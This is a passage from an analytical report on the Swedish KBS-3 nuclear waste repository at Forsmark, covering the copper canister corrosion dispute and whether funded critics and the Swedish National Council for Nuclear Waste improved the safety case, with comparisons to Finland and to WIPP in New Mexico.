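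On the same day, SSM recommended that the government approve the repository (SSM, *Pronouncement on repository applications made to the Swedish Government*). SSM assessed the canister, clay and rock together and thought SKB could meet the risk limit with a substantial margin. MKG wrote afterwards that many people inside SSM seemed to have disagreed, although SSM had told the court that it was united.

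SSM and the court disagreed partly for legal reasons. SSM could demand more evidence in the stepwise review, while the court had to decide whether the existing evidence was enough. But they also disagreed on the facts, since SSM thought the safety case already showed that the repository could meet the risk limit and the court did not.

On oxygen-free water, the court was generous to the critics, since most attempts to repeat the KTH result had failed. Its position on the other four points was stronger. Nobody disputes that sulphide corrodes copper, and the court had good reason to ask how uneven damage would affect SKB's risk calculation. An applicant that considers a process negligible should still calculate what happens if it is wrong. The court asked for this when it said that SKB might need a new scenario and would have to recalculate the total risk.

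### SKB's 2019 supplement

In June 2018 the government gave SKB a chance to respond, according to SSM's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. SKB stepped up its ongoing research and submitted a report on the five issues in April 2019. The report assessed each process and its importance for the repository's safety.

SKB saw no reason to expect more copper corrosion in oxygen-free water than standard thermodynamics predicts. It added that even the critics' data would mean a loss of only about 1 millimetre in a million years. Hultquist's group had warned of more than a metre in 100,000 years, so the two rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

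Much of this gap comes from what happens to the hydrogen. In the first KTH arrangement, a pump removed it continuously, so the copper could go on corroding. Around a canister, the hydrogen would have to diffuse out through compacted clay. If it escapes slowly, pressure builds up at the copper surface until the reaction stops, whether at 10⁻¹⁶ bar or at the 1 millibar measured at KTH. This is SKB's best argument because it works even if Szakálos and colleagues measured everything correctly, though it depends on the clay staying in place.

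SSM hired two outside experts to examine the supplement, and they reported in *Review Assignment for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority* (Scully and Hicks, 2019). In September 2019 SSM told the government that SKB had answered the court's questions satisfactorily and strengthened the conclusions of the safety case. SSM judged that the five processes would have little effect on the repository's overall ability to protect people. SSM's reviewers repeated this conclusion two years later in *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat från försökspaketen A3* (Strömberg, Egan and colleagues, 2021).

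The Council proposed that the government make approval conditional on new experiments in a repository-like environment, using the type of copper SKB intends for the canisters. The experiments could take place in a demonstration facility next to the repository. The Council also wanted more research on the cast-iron insert, which SKB had started to study late.

The environmental organisations still wanted the government to refuse permission or investigate further. They focused on a field test that SKB had been running since the 1990s and opened a few months after submitting the supplement.

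### Twenty years in the rock at Äspö

SKB started the Long Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT) to see what heat and groundwater do to bentonite. Between 1996 and 1999 it installed seven packages about 450 metres down in its underground laboratory at Äspö, near Oskarshamn. Each had a copper pipe 4.7 metres long with a heater inside and 38 rings of clay stacked around it. Four small copper plates, which SKB had weighed beforehand, sat in the clay. SKB opened three packages after one to two years and a fourth after six. In the autumn of 2019 it took up two more after 20 years in the rock and left one in place.

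Environmental organisations believed that the most corroded surfaces could show whether copper was a suitable material, and suspected that SKB did not want to publish the results. In September 2020, about a year after opening the packages, SKB published its findings in *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests* (Johansson, Svensson and colleagues, 2020).

| | Hotter package (120 °C) | Cooler package (90 °C) |
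|---|---|---|
| Pipe, hot part: average loss | 11.6 micrometres | 4.3 micrometres |
| Pipe, cold part: average loss | 0.4 micrometres | 0.35 micrometres |
| Plates in the clay: average loss | Up to 1.3 micrometres | From 0.6 micrometres |

The hot part of the pipe in the hotter package had thus lost an average of 0.58 micrometres a year. At this rate, a canister's copper shell would corrode away in about 86,000 years. The deepest pit on a plate was 57 micrometres, and if it kept deepening at a steady pace, it would go through the shell in about 17,500 years.

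SKB argued that corrosion had not continued at a steady pace. Installing the packages had trapped air in them, and Johansson and colleagues thought the oxygen had probably run out in less than a year. SKB calculated that the air contained enough oxygen to corrode all the copper surfaces to a depth of 13 micrometres. The actual loss, averaged over the whole pipe, was 5 micrometres in the hotter package and 1.5 in the cooler one.

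The earlier packages support this explanation. Their plates lost between 1.5 and 4.8 micrometres in one to six years, more than the plates that stayed in the rock for 20 years. If corrosion were steady, the plates left longest would have lost the most. The comparison is imperfect because conditions varied between packages, but it is the best evidence from LOT that corrosion slows down.

The pits are harder to interpret. Two spare plates that SKB had kept in a dry room had defects about 20 micrometres deep, and the acid used to remove corrosion products from the other plates may have deepened their pits. Mapping the surfaces with a microscope before the test began in the 1990s would have taken a few hours and might have prevented much of the dispute. SKB had not done this, so nobody could say how much of a pit had formed during the 20 years of the test and how much had been there from the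 start.

Johansson and colleagues listed other limitations. The pipes were not made of canister copper. Tubes leading into the clay had stood open to the tunnel air for four months, and no instrument had recorded when the packages became free of oxygen. According to the Council, the results could not show whether corrosion had stopped early or was still going on.

SSM decided to review SKB's work on the two packages. According to SSM's notes from a January 2021 meeting with the Council, the main focus was SKB's quality control, and the results were a second subject (SSM (2021)). SSM chose the British consultancy Galson Sciences from two bidders, partly because the firm had reviewed SKB's experiments before. The result was SSM's *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment* (2021).

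MKG sent SSM four submissions about the test, Milkas sent one, and two KTH researchers sent two. SSM and its consultants also met MKG, Naturskyddsföreningen and the researchers. MKG's director, Swahn, wrote directly to one of SSM's outside experts (*The copper corrosion results of the LOT experiment*, 2021). The KTH researchers, Szakálos and Leygraf, objected that a quality review was not enough (*Comments to the quality assurance review draft report of the SKB's LOT experiment*, 2021). They wanted SSM to identify the missing analyses and require SKB to carry them out before accepting the study.

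They had a point, because checking that a laboratory followed its procedures does not show whether it measured the right thing. But SSM also assessed the results. In March 2021 Strömberg and colleagues concluded that SKB's procedures were suitable, that the results were reliable, and that the corrosion was consistent with what is known to happen soon after closure. They also wrote that LOT could not by itself add anything definite on the court's five points, because SKB had not designed it to do so. MKG titled its response *The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) approves unscientific LOT experiment copper corrosion results*.

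SSM could have been more open in two respects. SKB had declined to hand over a few internal documents, including its list of risks for the project, its orders to the laboratories and the minutes of a steering group meeting, and SSM's staff only looked through them during a visit. The reviewers also came from a small group. Scully and Hicks, who had examined the 2019 supplement, both worked on the LOT review, and Galson had also carried out the 2010 quality review. MKG depended on a few scientists at KTH, and SSM's outside advice on copper was not much more varied.

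SKB published the corrosion results in September 2020, and MKG sent its first comments to SSM on 8 October. Östhammar's municipal council voted on its veto on 13 October, and SSM's review came five months later. The municipality could have waited for the review, and should have, given how much the canister mattered.

### How serious the risk was

The critics' strongest argument does not depend on a metre of corrosion. When SKB applied, its safety case required a thin metal shell to last longer than any human structure has, but its calculation left out several ways the shell could fail. Some of these, such as pitting, would damage a small area long before the average loss of metal became important. SKB, which needed the canister to work, also provided most of the money for research on it. The longest realistic test could not settle the main question because nobody had designed it to do so.

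They could also point out how much the canister depends on the clay. SSM published a model of what would happen if a canister got hot while the clay around it was badly damaged or missing from the beginning. In the model, the copper lasted up to 8,500 years. The modellers called this a highly unlikely event, so the result is little evidence of how long a typical canister would last. But in a repository with 6,000 canisters, unlikely events could still affect some of them, and the safety case has to include an estimate of how many.

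SKB's best case begins with the failed attempts to find enough corroded copper to match the hydrogen, which count against the KTH group's main objection. If the group was right, the clay would still trap the hydrogen and stop the reaction. Trapped oxygen is enough to explain the few micrometres of damage in LOT. Even if some canisters fail early, the iron insert, the clay and the rock still delay the release, and SKB calculated a risk well below the limit.

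By 2022, SKB had much the stronger case on the original question. The Council reached a similar view, though it still regarded the scientific controversy as unresolved. It wrote that corrosion in pure oxygen-free water was mainly of scientific interest, because the canisters will be in contact with mineral-rich groundwater, where sulphide, radiation and mechanical stress matter more.

The risk from sulphide is harder to dismiss. LOT provides little evidence about it, because the water supplied to the packages never contained more than 0.6 micromoles of sulphide per litre. The Council warned that if water eroded the clay, groundwater could reach the copper directly, and the damage would then depend on how fast the groundwater flowed and how much sulphide it carried. SSM considered the effect on the whole repository small. That judgement is probably right, but it rests on models of how clay,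 water and bacteria behave over periods too long for any experiment.

### The government's answer in 2022

The government agreed with SSM. When it approved the repository on 27 January 2022, it found that SKB had given satisfactory answers to the court's request for information about the canister, and that the repository used the best available technology.

The government did not adopt the Council's proposal for a separate condition on new copper experiments, because it thought SKB's research programme and the stepwise review would produce the knowledge anyway. But it wrote that research on essential questions, such as the durability of the canister, must not stop. SKB would have to report the remaining LOT results, make new safety analyses and do more research on copper corrosion, according to the translation in MKG's *The SKB R&D research programme report "Fud-22" is available in English*.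 The government also said continued research was mainly meant to optimise KBS-3, which suggests that it did not expect the research to change its mind about the method.

MKG asked SSM to make sure that SKB handled the last LOT package, which SKB planned to open in 2023, differently from the previous two. It also called for new tests with copper and clay in an environment so free of oxygen that nobody could blame pitting on a leak. This proposal was better than another argument about the old packages, and it resembles what the Council had asked for. SKB also had something to gain, since a clean test with no pitting would remove the critics' strongest evidence.

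In June 2026, about 40 years after Hultquist measured hydrogen above a piece of copper foil, SSM was still considering the question as part of its review of SKB's preliminary safety report. It has to decide whether the evidence on the canister is good enough for SKB to start digging.

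## Judging whether the scrutiny improved the safety case

The best candidate for an improvement is the supplement that SKB submitted in April 2019. It covered the five uncertainties about the copper canister that the environmental court had insisted be addressed before the government's decision. As a result, before approving the repository, the government saw analyses that SKB might otherwise have produced years later. But SKB's conclusion stayed the same, and several groups had been asking about the canister. Crediting MKG, Milkas or the Council with the supplement requires deciding what counts as an improvement and how to tell who caused it.

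### What counts as an improvement

A safety case improves if readers get better grounds for believing or doubting it, or if the facility it describes becomes safer. Five kinds of change leave traces in documents:

- The applicant corrects an error.
- The applicant produces new evidence, such as an experiment or a calculation.
- The applicant changes the design or the site.
- The government or the regulator adds a licence condition.
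- The applicant states an uncertainty more openly.

The 2019 supplement was new evidence. An analysis that confirms an earlier conclusion is still useful if it could have produced a different result. Openness about uncertainty is also useful, though easy to undervalue. If SKB admits that it doesn't know how fast the clay will erode, SSM knows what to investigate and the government knows what it is approving, even though the repository itself is no safer.

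Some changes on the list are not improvements. A new design can solve one problem and create another, and a licence condition can require engineers to write pointless reports. Someone technically competent therefore has to judge whether each change helped.

The list leaves out public trust and wide participation because trust in a repository can rise without any change to the copper or the clay. Both may still be good reasons to pay for scrutiny, and they were among the Swedish government's reasons. When the government considered extra money for 2011, the Council (Kärnavfallsrådet) gave a similar reason, calling the existing support positive because it made a broader discussion easier. Most Swedish evaluations have measured participation and appreciation, so they don't show whether the scrutiny improved safety.

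### Assigning the credit

MKG and the Council commented on so much over the years that after almost any change they could have found an old letter asking for it. Three checks make it harder to claim too much:

1. Who first raised the point in a dated document?
2. Had SSM or the international peer review raised it too?
3. Does a later document from SKB, SSM, the court or the government show a change in response?

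The peer review matters because a critic deserves less credit for a point that other specialists would have made anyway. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) describes the process in *International peer review of repository application*. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) assembled a team of ten from Europe, Japan and North America, led by Michael Sailer of the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute for applied ecology. The NEA had to tell SSM if it had reason to think that any member had ties to SKB. The team found the application well substantiated on the whole and suggested areas for SKB to develop further. It reported in the summer of 2012, so it can't have been the source of any point a critic had put in writing earlier.

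The table applies the checks to five issues.

| Issue | Who raised it | The regulator's position | Documented change | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper corrosion | KTH researchers in 1986; MKG pressed the government in 2008 | Published a test in 1995; in 2018 wanted to settle the rest in the stepwise review | The court's objections in 2018 and SKB's supplement in 2019 | Shared between the researchers, the organisations, the Council and the court |
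| Alternatives to KBS-3 | Swedish researchers studied boreholes in the 1980s; MKG evaluated them in 2006 | Considered it disproportionate to wait for boreholes | None; the court accepted SKB's brief treatment | None |
| Passing information to future generations | The Council and MKG, over many years | Not established | The government required SKB to report its measures in later research programmes | Possible for the Council, but unproven |
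| Human and organisational factors | The Council, repeatedly | Not established | SKB's 2022 programme mentioned the subject without developing it | None shown |
| Social science research | The Council in 2002 | Paid for some itself | SKB's own programme, 2004–2011 | Good for the Council, but the safety case did not change |

MKG raised the copper issue early, though it was not the first to do so. In April 2008 it commented on SKB's latest research programme in a report it produced with money from the Nuclear Waste Fund. That October, MKG (2008) wrote to the government that the industry had been working on results from copper experiments at Äspö for more than two years without publishing them. It urged the government to consult SSM and the Council before deciding on the programme. A member of parliament had already tabled a motion on the same subject. The Council held its international conference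 on copper about a year later, but the timing does not prove that MKG's letter influenced it.

The organisations' best claim to credit comes from the 2017 hearing. MKG and Naturskyddsföreningen used the KTH researchers' evidence to argue that the canister questions could not be left to the stepwise review, and the court agreed. The court might have reached the same conclusion without the organisations, since it had two technical experts of its own and anyone could speak at the hearing, including the researchers. But a small group of corrosion scientists would have found it hard to follow a licensing case for six years by themselves.

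The critics therefore probably helped to get the evidence produced earlier. The timing matters a good deal because a government can refuse a licence more easily than a regulator can stop a half-built repository.

The scrutiny failed most clearly on deep boreholes, which the organisations pressed for over more than a decade without changing SKB's method. The consultation was never a good place to argue for them. In a study published by SKB (2006), researchers found that the consultation meetings included no systematic discussion of how to weigh the values behind different disposal solutions. MKG's work gave the court and the government a fuller account of the alternative, but neither acted on it.

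Records of what lies under Forsmark could make people less likely to drill into it, a risk that copper and clay cannot reduce. According to Miljödepartementet, the government's decision on the 2019 research programme obliged SKB to report in later programmes what it is doing to preserve information. The environmental court had also suggested considering a trial period for this question when it came to grant the permit. The Council had written about the subject for years, but anyone assessing its influence should compare the government's reasons with the Council's opinion on the same programme before giving it credit.

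The Council had the most room to contribute on human and organisational factors. SKI, SSM's predecessor, explained in its review of SKB's 2007 programme, *Review Statement and Evaluation of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management* (2008), that a safety authority naturally concentrates on technical and scientific problems. Yet the Council still complained in its final report that SKB had not developed the subject of human and organisational factors.

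The Council's influence on SKB's social science research is clearer than the research's benefit to the safety case. The Council had asked for such research in an opinion on SKB's 2001 programme. KASAM (2007) adds that the ministry sent one of the Council's later letters to agencies and organisations for comment, and that they agreed more of this research was needed than SKB was doing. *Utvärdering av Kärnavfallsrådets genomlysningsprogram* (Hanberger and Mårald, 2009), an evaluation of the Council's hearings, reports that SKB's social science programme dealt mostly with finding a site, and also with local decisions, local economies and attitudes to nuclear waste. The research may have helped SKB deal with municipalities, but it did not show how long a canister would last.

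The three checks cannot show whether an SKB engineer wrote a report more carefully because MKG would read it, since no letter would record this. They can also overstate the influence of a critic who asks for hundreds of things and is bound to be the first to ask for some of them, so an evaluation should also count the requests that failed. MKG made five main points at the 2017 hearing. The court agreed with much of two of them, that the evidence on the canister was too weak and that postponing the question was wrong. It did not adopt the other three, and the government approved the repository in 2022 despite all five.

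### Thirty-six interviews about the Council

Grauers Berggren and colleagues had only October and November 2022 for the study that the Council commissioned before it closed. They called it a preliminary study and restricted it to the years from 2009. They read documents and interviewed 36 people:

| Group | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Current and former members and experts of the Council, and its secretariat | 15 |
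| The two municipalities and the nuclear municipalities' joint body | 7 |
| SSM and the government offices | 4 |
| Experts from Finland, Belgium, Germany and the United States | 4 |
| SKB | 2 |
| MKG and Milkas | 2 |
| Other researchers | 2 |

More than 40 per cent of the interviews were with the Council's own people. The consultants decided which groups to include and how many people to interview, but the Council chose the individuals. Grauers Berggren and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased the results. They nevertheless thought the respondents were well suited to the task, and noted that some had criticised the Council. Only one respondent came from the government offices, although the Council existed to advise the government.

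Most respondents valued the Council as a source of knowledge, as a meeting place, or for raising questions outside engineering. But the consultants found it hard to identify concrete effects on the repository process and described the Council's influence on it as general. They recommended a larger study of what would have happened without the Council.

The Council picked the respondents, and many were its own members. Their praise is therefore less informative, but the lack of concrete effects is more significant, because they had every reason to mention a changed calculation or a new experiment if they knew of one. Current members did see more concrete effects than outsiders did, and thought their opinions on the research programmes had influenced SKB's work and attitudes.

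The consultants were also unlikely to find such effects with their method, because almost all the documents they studied were the Council's own publications and minutes or government instructions to it. An effect on the safety case would show up in SKB's reports and SSM's reviews. A better study would check whether SKB's next research programme answered each request in the Council's opinions. The last opinion contained about a dozen requests. If the four before it had as many, a researcher could trace all of them, about sixty, in a few weeks.

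The groups disagreed about how useful the Council had been:

- **Municipalities.** They were the most satisfied users, and particularly valued the Council's help with legal questions, such as who is responsible for the repository after closure. All but one of their representatives said the Council had raised issues that SKB and SSM had not, and one said it kept raising issues that the other two regarded as finished.
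- **Environmental organisations.** They valued the meetings and the Council's work on preserving information. One representative doubted that the scientific discussion could be as good without it.
- **Officials.** They agreed that the Council had covered ground outside SSM's remit, and one said that it had to some extent led SSM and SKB to consider new questions. They were less sure how much its independent expertise had been worth.
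- **Industry.** Its representatives named no benefit to themselves. One said the Council mainly took up questions that were already in the air.

Only two people spoke for the industry and two for the environmental organisations, and these differences are little more than one would expect from each side's interests. The municipalities' answers deserve more weight because there were more of them and the municipalities had to use the reports.

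The most valuable testimony in the study came from officials who were annoyed with the Council. In 2018 the Council drew attention to uncertainty about how much a canister could corrode without endangering the repository. Some officials thought it had taken a stand on a question outside its role and competence, but they also said that this had led SSM to carry out several studies. Their claim is believable because they had no reason to exaggerate the influence of an intervention they disapproved of.

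The evidence is still incomplete because Grauers Berggren and colleagues do not say which studies the officials meant. SSM and its predecessor had been publishing work on copper since 1995, and SSM had to review SKB's 2019 supplement regardless of the Council's view. Confirming the claim would require the title of a study and a record of why SSM ordered it.

Respondents could say little about whether the government had listened to the Council. Several said that governments in this period had taken no great interest in the repository, or therefore in the Council's assessments. A council that can only advise can't have much effect on an uninterested minister, so it has to work through a court, regulator or municipality that can make demands of the applicant.

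### The government's verdict on the organisations

The government's environment ministry, Miljödepartementet, assessed the funded organisations in a July 2022 memorandum that proposed restoring their money from the Nuclear Waste Fund. The ministry concluded that they had helped to examine from all sides whether to allow the repository, and had increased knowledge and openness in both examinations. In its view, this had given the public more insight and made the process more democratic.

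The ministry gave no example of SKB having redone an analysis or corrected an error. The memorandum summarises Statskontoret's 2008 evaluation, which found that the grants had improved the consultations. But SKB did not apply until three years later, so Statskontoret could not assess what the organisations would contribute to the review of the application. Better consultations may also lead to a better safety case, but that would need separate evidence.

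The ministry also argued that a thorough review reduces the risk that the state will have to pay costs that the reactor owners are responsible for. This makes sense, because the owners can pay to correct a mistake if it is found while they still exist. But the ministry did not show that the organisations had found such a mistake.

In its memorandum proposing the grants, the ministry left out its best evidence, which was that the court had shared the organisations' doubts about the canister. Perhaps the government did not want to raise those doubts again, having declared them answered six months earlier. The ministry was also proposing to fund the organisations, so one would expect it to speak well of them. Its verdict is therefore weak evidence that the organisations improved the safety case, though it is good evidence that the government valued their participation.

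### Did participation mainly make the project acceptable?

Some social scientists think the grants and hearings mainly gave the project legitimacy. By the time public money reached the critics, SKB had already chosen its method, done most of the research and narrowed the search to two municipalities. The critics could speak at every stage, which allowed the government to say it had heard everyone, but SKB and the government kept the important choices, and the government kept the final decision. On this view, paying the critics was a cheap way to make a largely settled decision look open.

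At a hearing on participation and democracy, the sociologist Soneryd presented her research on the consultations (Kärnavfallsrådet 2008). She had found that they led SKB to take up new questions, but also strengthened its position as the expert and did nothing to reduce the imbalance of power between the company and the public. Hanberger and Mårald cite an analysis of the debate by the researcher Orla Vigsø, who saw the Council as a potential ally of SKB.

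The official reasons for the arrangement also concern public acceptance. One aim of the 2004 bill was broad acceptance of the decisions, and one aim of the 2022 memorandum was to secure public support for them. In a report for the same hearing, Kärnavfallsrådet (2008) noted that other countries had come to see Sweden as a forerunner in participation and transparency. This reputation is useful to SKB regardless of whether the canister lasts.

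Saida Lâarouchi Engström, who was responsible for SKB's environmental impact assessment, replied to Soneryd at the hearing that SKB had listened to people living near the sites and learned from their questions. Engström also criticized the study for ignoring that society had given the company the task of delivering a proposal. That is a fair description of SKB's duty, but it does not answer the point about power, because a company can listen carefully and still decide everything itself.

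The events of 2018 are a better reply to the critique. A court advised the government not to approve the repository yet, and its opinion included the critics' main argument. That is hard to explain if participation served only to make the project acceptable. SKB had to produce analyses that it had not planned to submit at that stage and that SSM had been willing to wait for. The critique is therefore right about the choice of method, which years of participation did not change, but wrong about the evidence on the canister.

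Participation also did not reliably produce trust. Hanberger and Mårald carried out their evaluation for the Council over six weeks at the end of 2009. They interviewed representatives of ten organisations and agencies, and sent a questionnaire to people who had attended the hearings. Among the 121 who answered, confidence in the Council and the regulator had risen, but confidence in the government had fallen. The respondents were self-selected and knew the subject well, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do suggest that well-informed people can leave a hearing with less trust in some of the authorities.

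People have good reason to trust a repository more after a competent opponent has tried to find fault with it and SKB has had to answer. But a government could gain the same trust from meetings that change nothing. A funder can guard against this by asking for a yearly list of the changes that followed from the critics' comments, and by considering attendance figures separately.

### Finland without the grants

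Finland licensed nearly the same method without grants like the Swedish ones. Its waste company, Posiva, applied for a construction licence in December 2012 and received it in November 2015. SKB applied in March 2011 and waited almost eleven years for the government's approval. In June 2026 it was still waiting for SSM to let it start work in the rock. Posiva applied for its operating licence at the end of 2021 and received it in October 2026.

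Finland's example shows that a country can license a KBS-3 repository without paying environmental organisations to review it, and that a competent regulator can accept the method without pressure from funded critics. A supporter of the Swedish grants who claims they were necessary for responsible approval has to explain what the Finnish authorities got wrong.

A licence shows that a safety case met the authority's requirements, but not how far it exceeded them, and the Finnish and Swedish authorities applied different requirements. The two countries also differ in their rock, laws and regulators, so we cannot attribute any difference between their safety cases to Sweden's grants to critics alone.

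The Swedish scrutiny also reached Finland. Hultquist and Szakálos's challenge to the copper canister applied to Posiva's canister too, and Posiva ran its own tests of whether copper gives off hydrogen. The Council translated its main reports into English, so Finnish engineers and officials could read the criticism that Sweden had paid for. Finland therefore cannot show what a KBS-3 safety case would look like without such criticism.

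The critics were not responsible for all of Sweden's delay. SSM and the court took almost seven years to examine the application. SKB then needed about fifteen months to answer the court's objections, and the government took almost three more years to decide. The objections may have lengthened that last stage too, but the government caused some of the delay.

A more useful comparison would examine how Posiva and SKB dealt with each of the court's five points about the canister before and after January 2018. If Posiva had by then already done analyses equivalent to those SKB added later, the Swedish critics mostly made SKB catch up. If Posiva added them only after SKB did, the critics may have improved both companies' safety cases.

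### The Environmental Evaluation Group in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a repository for waste containing plutonium and similar elements from the American nuclear weapons programme. It lies 655 metres down in a thick bed of salt. The Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), a technical group with scientists on its staff, reviewed it for the state from 1978. The US Department of Energy, which was building the repository, paid for the review. In 1989 federal law placed the group under a state university, the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology.

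EEG's own account of its achievements is far more concrete than anything in the Swedish evaluations. In *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, Neill and Chaturvedi describe how EEG recommended in 1981 that the department deepen a borehole near the planned repository. At the end of that year, drillers extended it from 834.5 to 1,197.4 metres and struck pressurised brine at 919.5 metres. If someone later drilled through the repository into the brine, it could carry radioactive substances upwards. On EEG's recommendation, the department moved the repository two kilometres south.

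This does well on all three checks, because the recommendation came before the discovery and the site changed afterwards. The result was less clear-cut, though, because the brine appears to extend under the new location too. EEG still thought the move worthwhile because the rock there was less disturbed. Moving away from brine was also not a new idea, since the project had already changed sites after drillers hit a brine reservoir in 1975, three years before EEG existed.

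EEG also influenced the container that carries waste to WIPP. In 1986 it documented that the first design, which was rectangular, did not meet the requirement for double containment of larger amounts of plutonium. The department argued for several years that double containment would mean smaller loads, more journeys, more traffic deaths and higher costs. It then switched to a cylindrical design with double containment, which holds 42 drums per shipment instead of 36 and costs less to make.

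Other changes were smaller. After EEG's reports on the hoist that lowers waste into the mine, the department modified the valves and replaced annual inspections with daily ones. It also dropped a plan to put waste in the repository for experiments before showing that WIPP met the disposal standards. Neill and Chaturvedi credit other reviewers as well as EEG for that decision. The plan had by then shrunk from 200,000 drums to 100, so the department may have been abandoning it anyway.

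Neill was EEG's director and Chaturvedi worked there, so this is a self-assessment, and it lists no recommendation that proved wrong. But they give dates, depths and report numbers that a sceptic can check against the department's records. SRIC, an environmental organisation in New Mexico, keeps a list of EEG's reports that shows how specific the work was. One report estimates the probability that the hoist's brakes would fail, and another examines whether oil companies pumping salt water underground could cause problems for the repository.

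EEG had several advantages over MKG and the Council. It started four years before excavation began, when moving the repository would still have cost little, whereas MKG started after SKB had settled on its method. EEG also built its own radiochemistry laboratory and took its own samples of air, water and soil. Finally, it benefited from the state's legal power. New Mexico's 1981 settlement of its lawsuit against the department required the department to carry out the geological studies that EEG had recommended.

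A Swedish EEG would probably also have found less, even with equally good staff. At WIPP, the department regulated the safety of its own workers, and EEG was the only full-time outside body reviewing the plant's design and operation. In Sweden, SSM already did much of that work. The comparison shows that a technical reviewer paid with the developer's money can get a site and a design changed, but not how many such changes Sweden missed by funding environmental organisations and a part-time council instead.

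EEG was also willing to approve the repository. In March 1998 it published *Evaluation of the WIPP Project's Compliance with the EPA Radiation Protection Standards* (Neill, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 1998). The Environmental Protection Agency certified WIPP two months later (Chaturvedi, Neill and colleagues, 1999, *Long Term and Operational Safety Issues at the WIPP*). In slides for a federal commission, Neill recalled that EEG had found WIPP met the standards and had recommended using it (Neill, 2010, *Essential Elements of a State Technical Review and Lessons Unlearned on RAWD*). He thought public confidence in EEG's evaluation was part of the reason for WIPP's success.

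EEG thus gave the project legitimacy, just as critics say the Swedish arrangement did, but only after it had got the repository moved and the container redesigned. A reviewer's objections are also more convincing if it is willing to endorse a project. MKG had less of this advantage by 2017, when it was asking the court to reject the application, and Milkas had opposed the method from the start.

EEG disbanded in 2004, five years after the first waste arrived, according to KUNM's *WIPP* (2014). In February 2014 a waste drum burst underground. New Mexico Tech's eight-member *WIPP Site Incident Independent Review (WSIIR) Team* examined the accident and the earlier investigations of it. Workers had packed the drum at Los Alamos, hundreds of kilometres away, and there is no evidence that EEG would have noticed the mistake had it still been operating.

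In a 2016 settlement with the state over alleged breaches of hazardous waste rules, the department agreed to pay for outside reviews again, one every three years. The most recent is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Third Triennial Review Final Report* (2025). The reviewers check whether WIPP complies with environmental regulations, a much narrower task than asking what lies under the repository.

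## Keeping scrutiny going after the licence

The government approved the repository in January 2022 on the basis of a reference design that was still partly theoretical and that SKB will go on developing until the repository closes. In its last opinion, in December 2022, Kärnavfallsrådet pointed out that SKB had not yet set final acceptance criteria for the canister system. SKB had also found that it would have to weld on the bottom of each canister as well as the lid, because a manufacturing method was no longer available. This adds one weld that has to hold on each of more than 6,000 canisters.

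The Council closed two days after delivering that opinion. MKG shut its office exactly a year later.

### What SSM still has to approve

According to government bill 2023/24:41, from November 2023, SSM's stepwise review will last about ten years, until routine operation begins around 2038, and the repository will close some 60 years after that. That start date already looks too early. SKB expects to deposit the first canister about ten years after SSM approves the start of construction, and it was still waiting for that approval in June 2026. Three years of trial operation follow, so routine operation can hardly begin before 2039.

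Much of the new evidence will also reach SSM through the stepwise review, which outsiders find harder to follow. SKB wrote in its 2022 research programme that it would describe research for licensed facilities in more detail in the stepwise review than in the research programmes. Outsiders can comment on the research programmes, but no law gives them a defined role in the stepwise review. In 2019 a government inquiry proposed that SSM consult those affected at each step, but the government was still considering this in November 2023. The Council also expected SKB to disclose less as the project became more industrial, because supplier contracts would require secrecy.

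Questions about the canister are among those still open. The 2025 research programme, as quoted by Milkas (2025), includes experiments on how sulphide corrodes copper and whether the damage can concentrate in one place. SKB also plans to study whether hydrogen can enter the canister materials and whether radiation makes them brittle. The environmental court raised all these subjects in 2018. SKB was still preparing a plan for analysing the copper from the last package in the LOT experiment.

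SSM can refuse approval if the results are bad, but each year of construction makes a refusal more expensive. An outside reviewer is therefore most useful in the first years after the licence, when SKB can still change the design cheaply.

### The Council's last six months

The Social Democratic government could have extended the Council's mandate under the 2018 directive, but in July 2022 it announced that the mandate would expire at the end of the year. The Council explains in its final report that the government no longer saw a need for advice on a repository it had already approved.

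On 8 September, three days before the general election, Kärnavfallsrådet (2022) asked to continue for five more years. It wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived the debate on new reactors, but that there was hardly any analysis of what to do with their waste. It added that small modular reactors might produce new kinds of waste that would need examining from several disciplines, and that closing down nuclear power would need reviewing too. The Council also cited the 70 years of work remaining on the repository and its own unfinished review of SKB's 2022 research programme.

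A new centre-right government refused the request on 3 November. That month it also announced its support for building new reactors. The Forsmark repository is meant only for the about 12,000 tonnes of fuel from existing reactors.

The government had reasonable grounds for closing the Council. Its main advisory task was finished, SSM had a legal duty to review SKB's work, and nobody had yet ordered the reactors whose waste the Council wanted to discuss. But the government could easily have granted a shorter extension. Six more months would have given the Council its usual nine months to review the research programme, instead of three.

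The Council's better argument for a longer extension was about the state's own liability. Since 2020, the state has been legally responsible for safety if nobody else can be held responsible, and for the repository after closure. It therefore needs to know what it will take over. SKB is a private company and SSM concentrates on radiation safety, so the Council thought the government also needed advice from a body with a broader remit.

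The Council proposed two possible replacements in the final report. The government could ask SSM or a research funder to set up an independent centre for nuclear waste research at a university, or it could appoint a new committee with an updated mandate. Either would examine the research programmes and the safety reports in the stepwise review, hold meetings between the parties and follow developments abroad.

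A university centre would probably be stronger than a new committee. It could employ researchers instead of relying on their spare time, and it would not need a minister to fill its empty seats. A research funder should pay for it rather than SSM, because the centre would examine SSM's judgements, among other things. A new committee would be quicker to set up, but the government could let it expire as easily as it did the old one.

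The last opinion also proposed moving the rules on research into spent fuel from the Nuclear Activities Act to the Environmental Code, mainly with new reactors in mind. The Code's general rules on knowledge and precaution would then apply to the research. This might have helped a little, but less than money for reviewers would have, since the Supreme Administrative Court held a few months later that those rules leave the government considerable room for judgement.

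### The proposal to bring back the grants

The Council had also tried to secure the critics' funding. In January 2019 it asked the environment ministry to let the Nuclear Waste Fund pay environmental organisations again, because yearly grants from the state budget made it hard for them to build up knowledge. MKG sent a similar request that April. The ministry ordered an inquiry on 22 June 2021, according to Milkas' *Kommentar med anledning av Miljödepartementets beslut och uppdragsbeskrivning 22 juni 2021* (2021).

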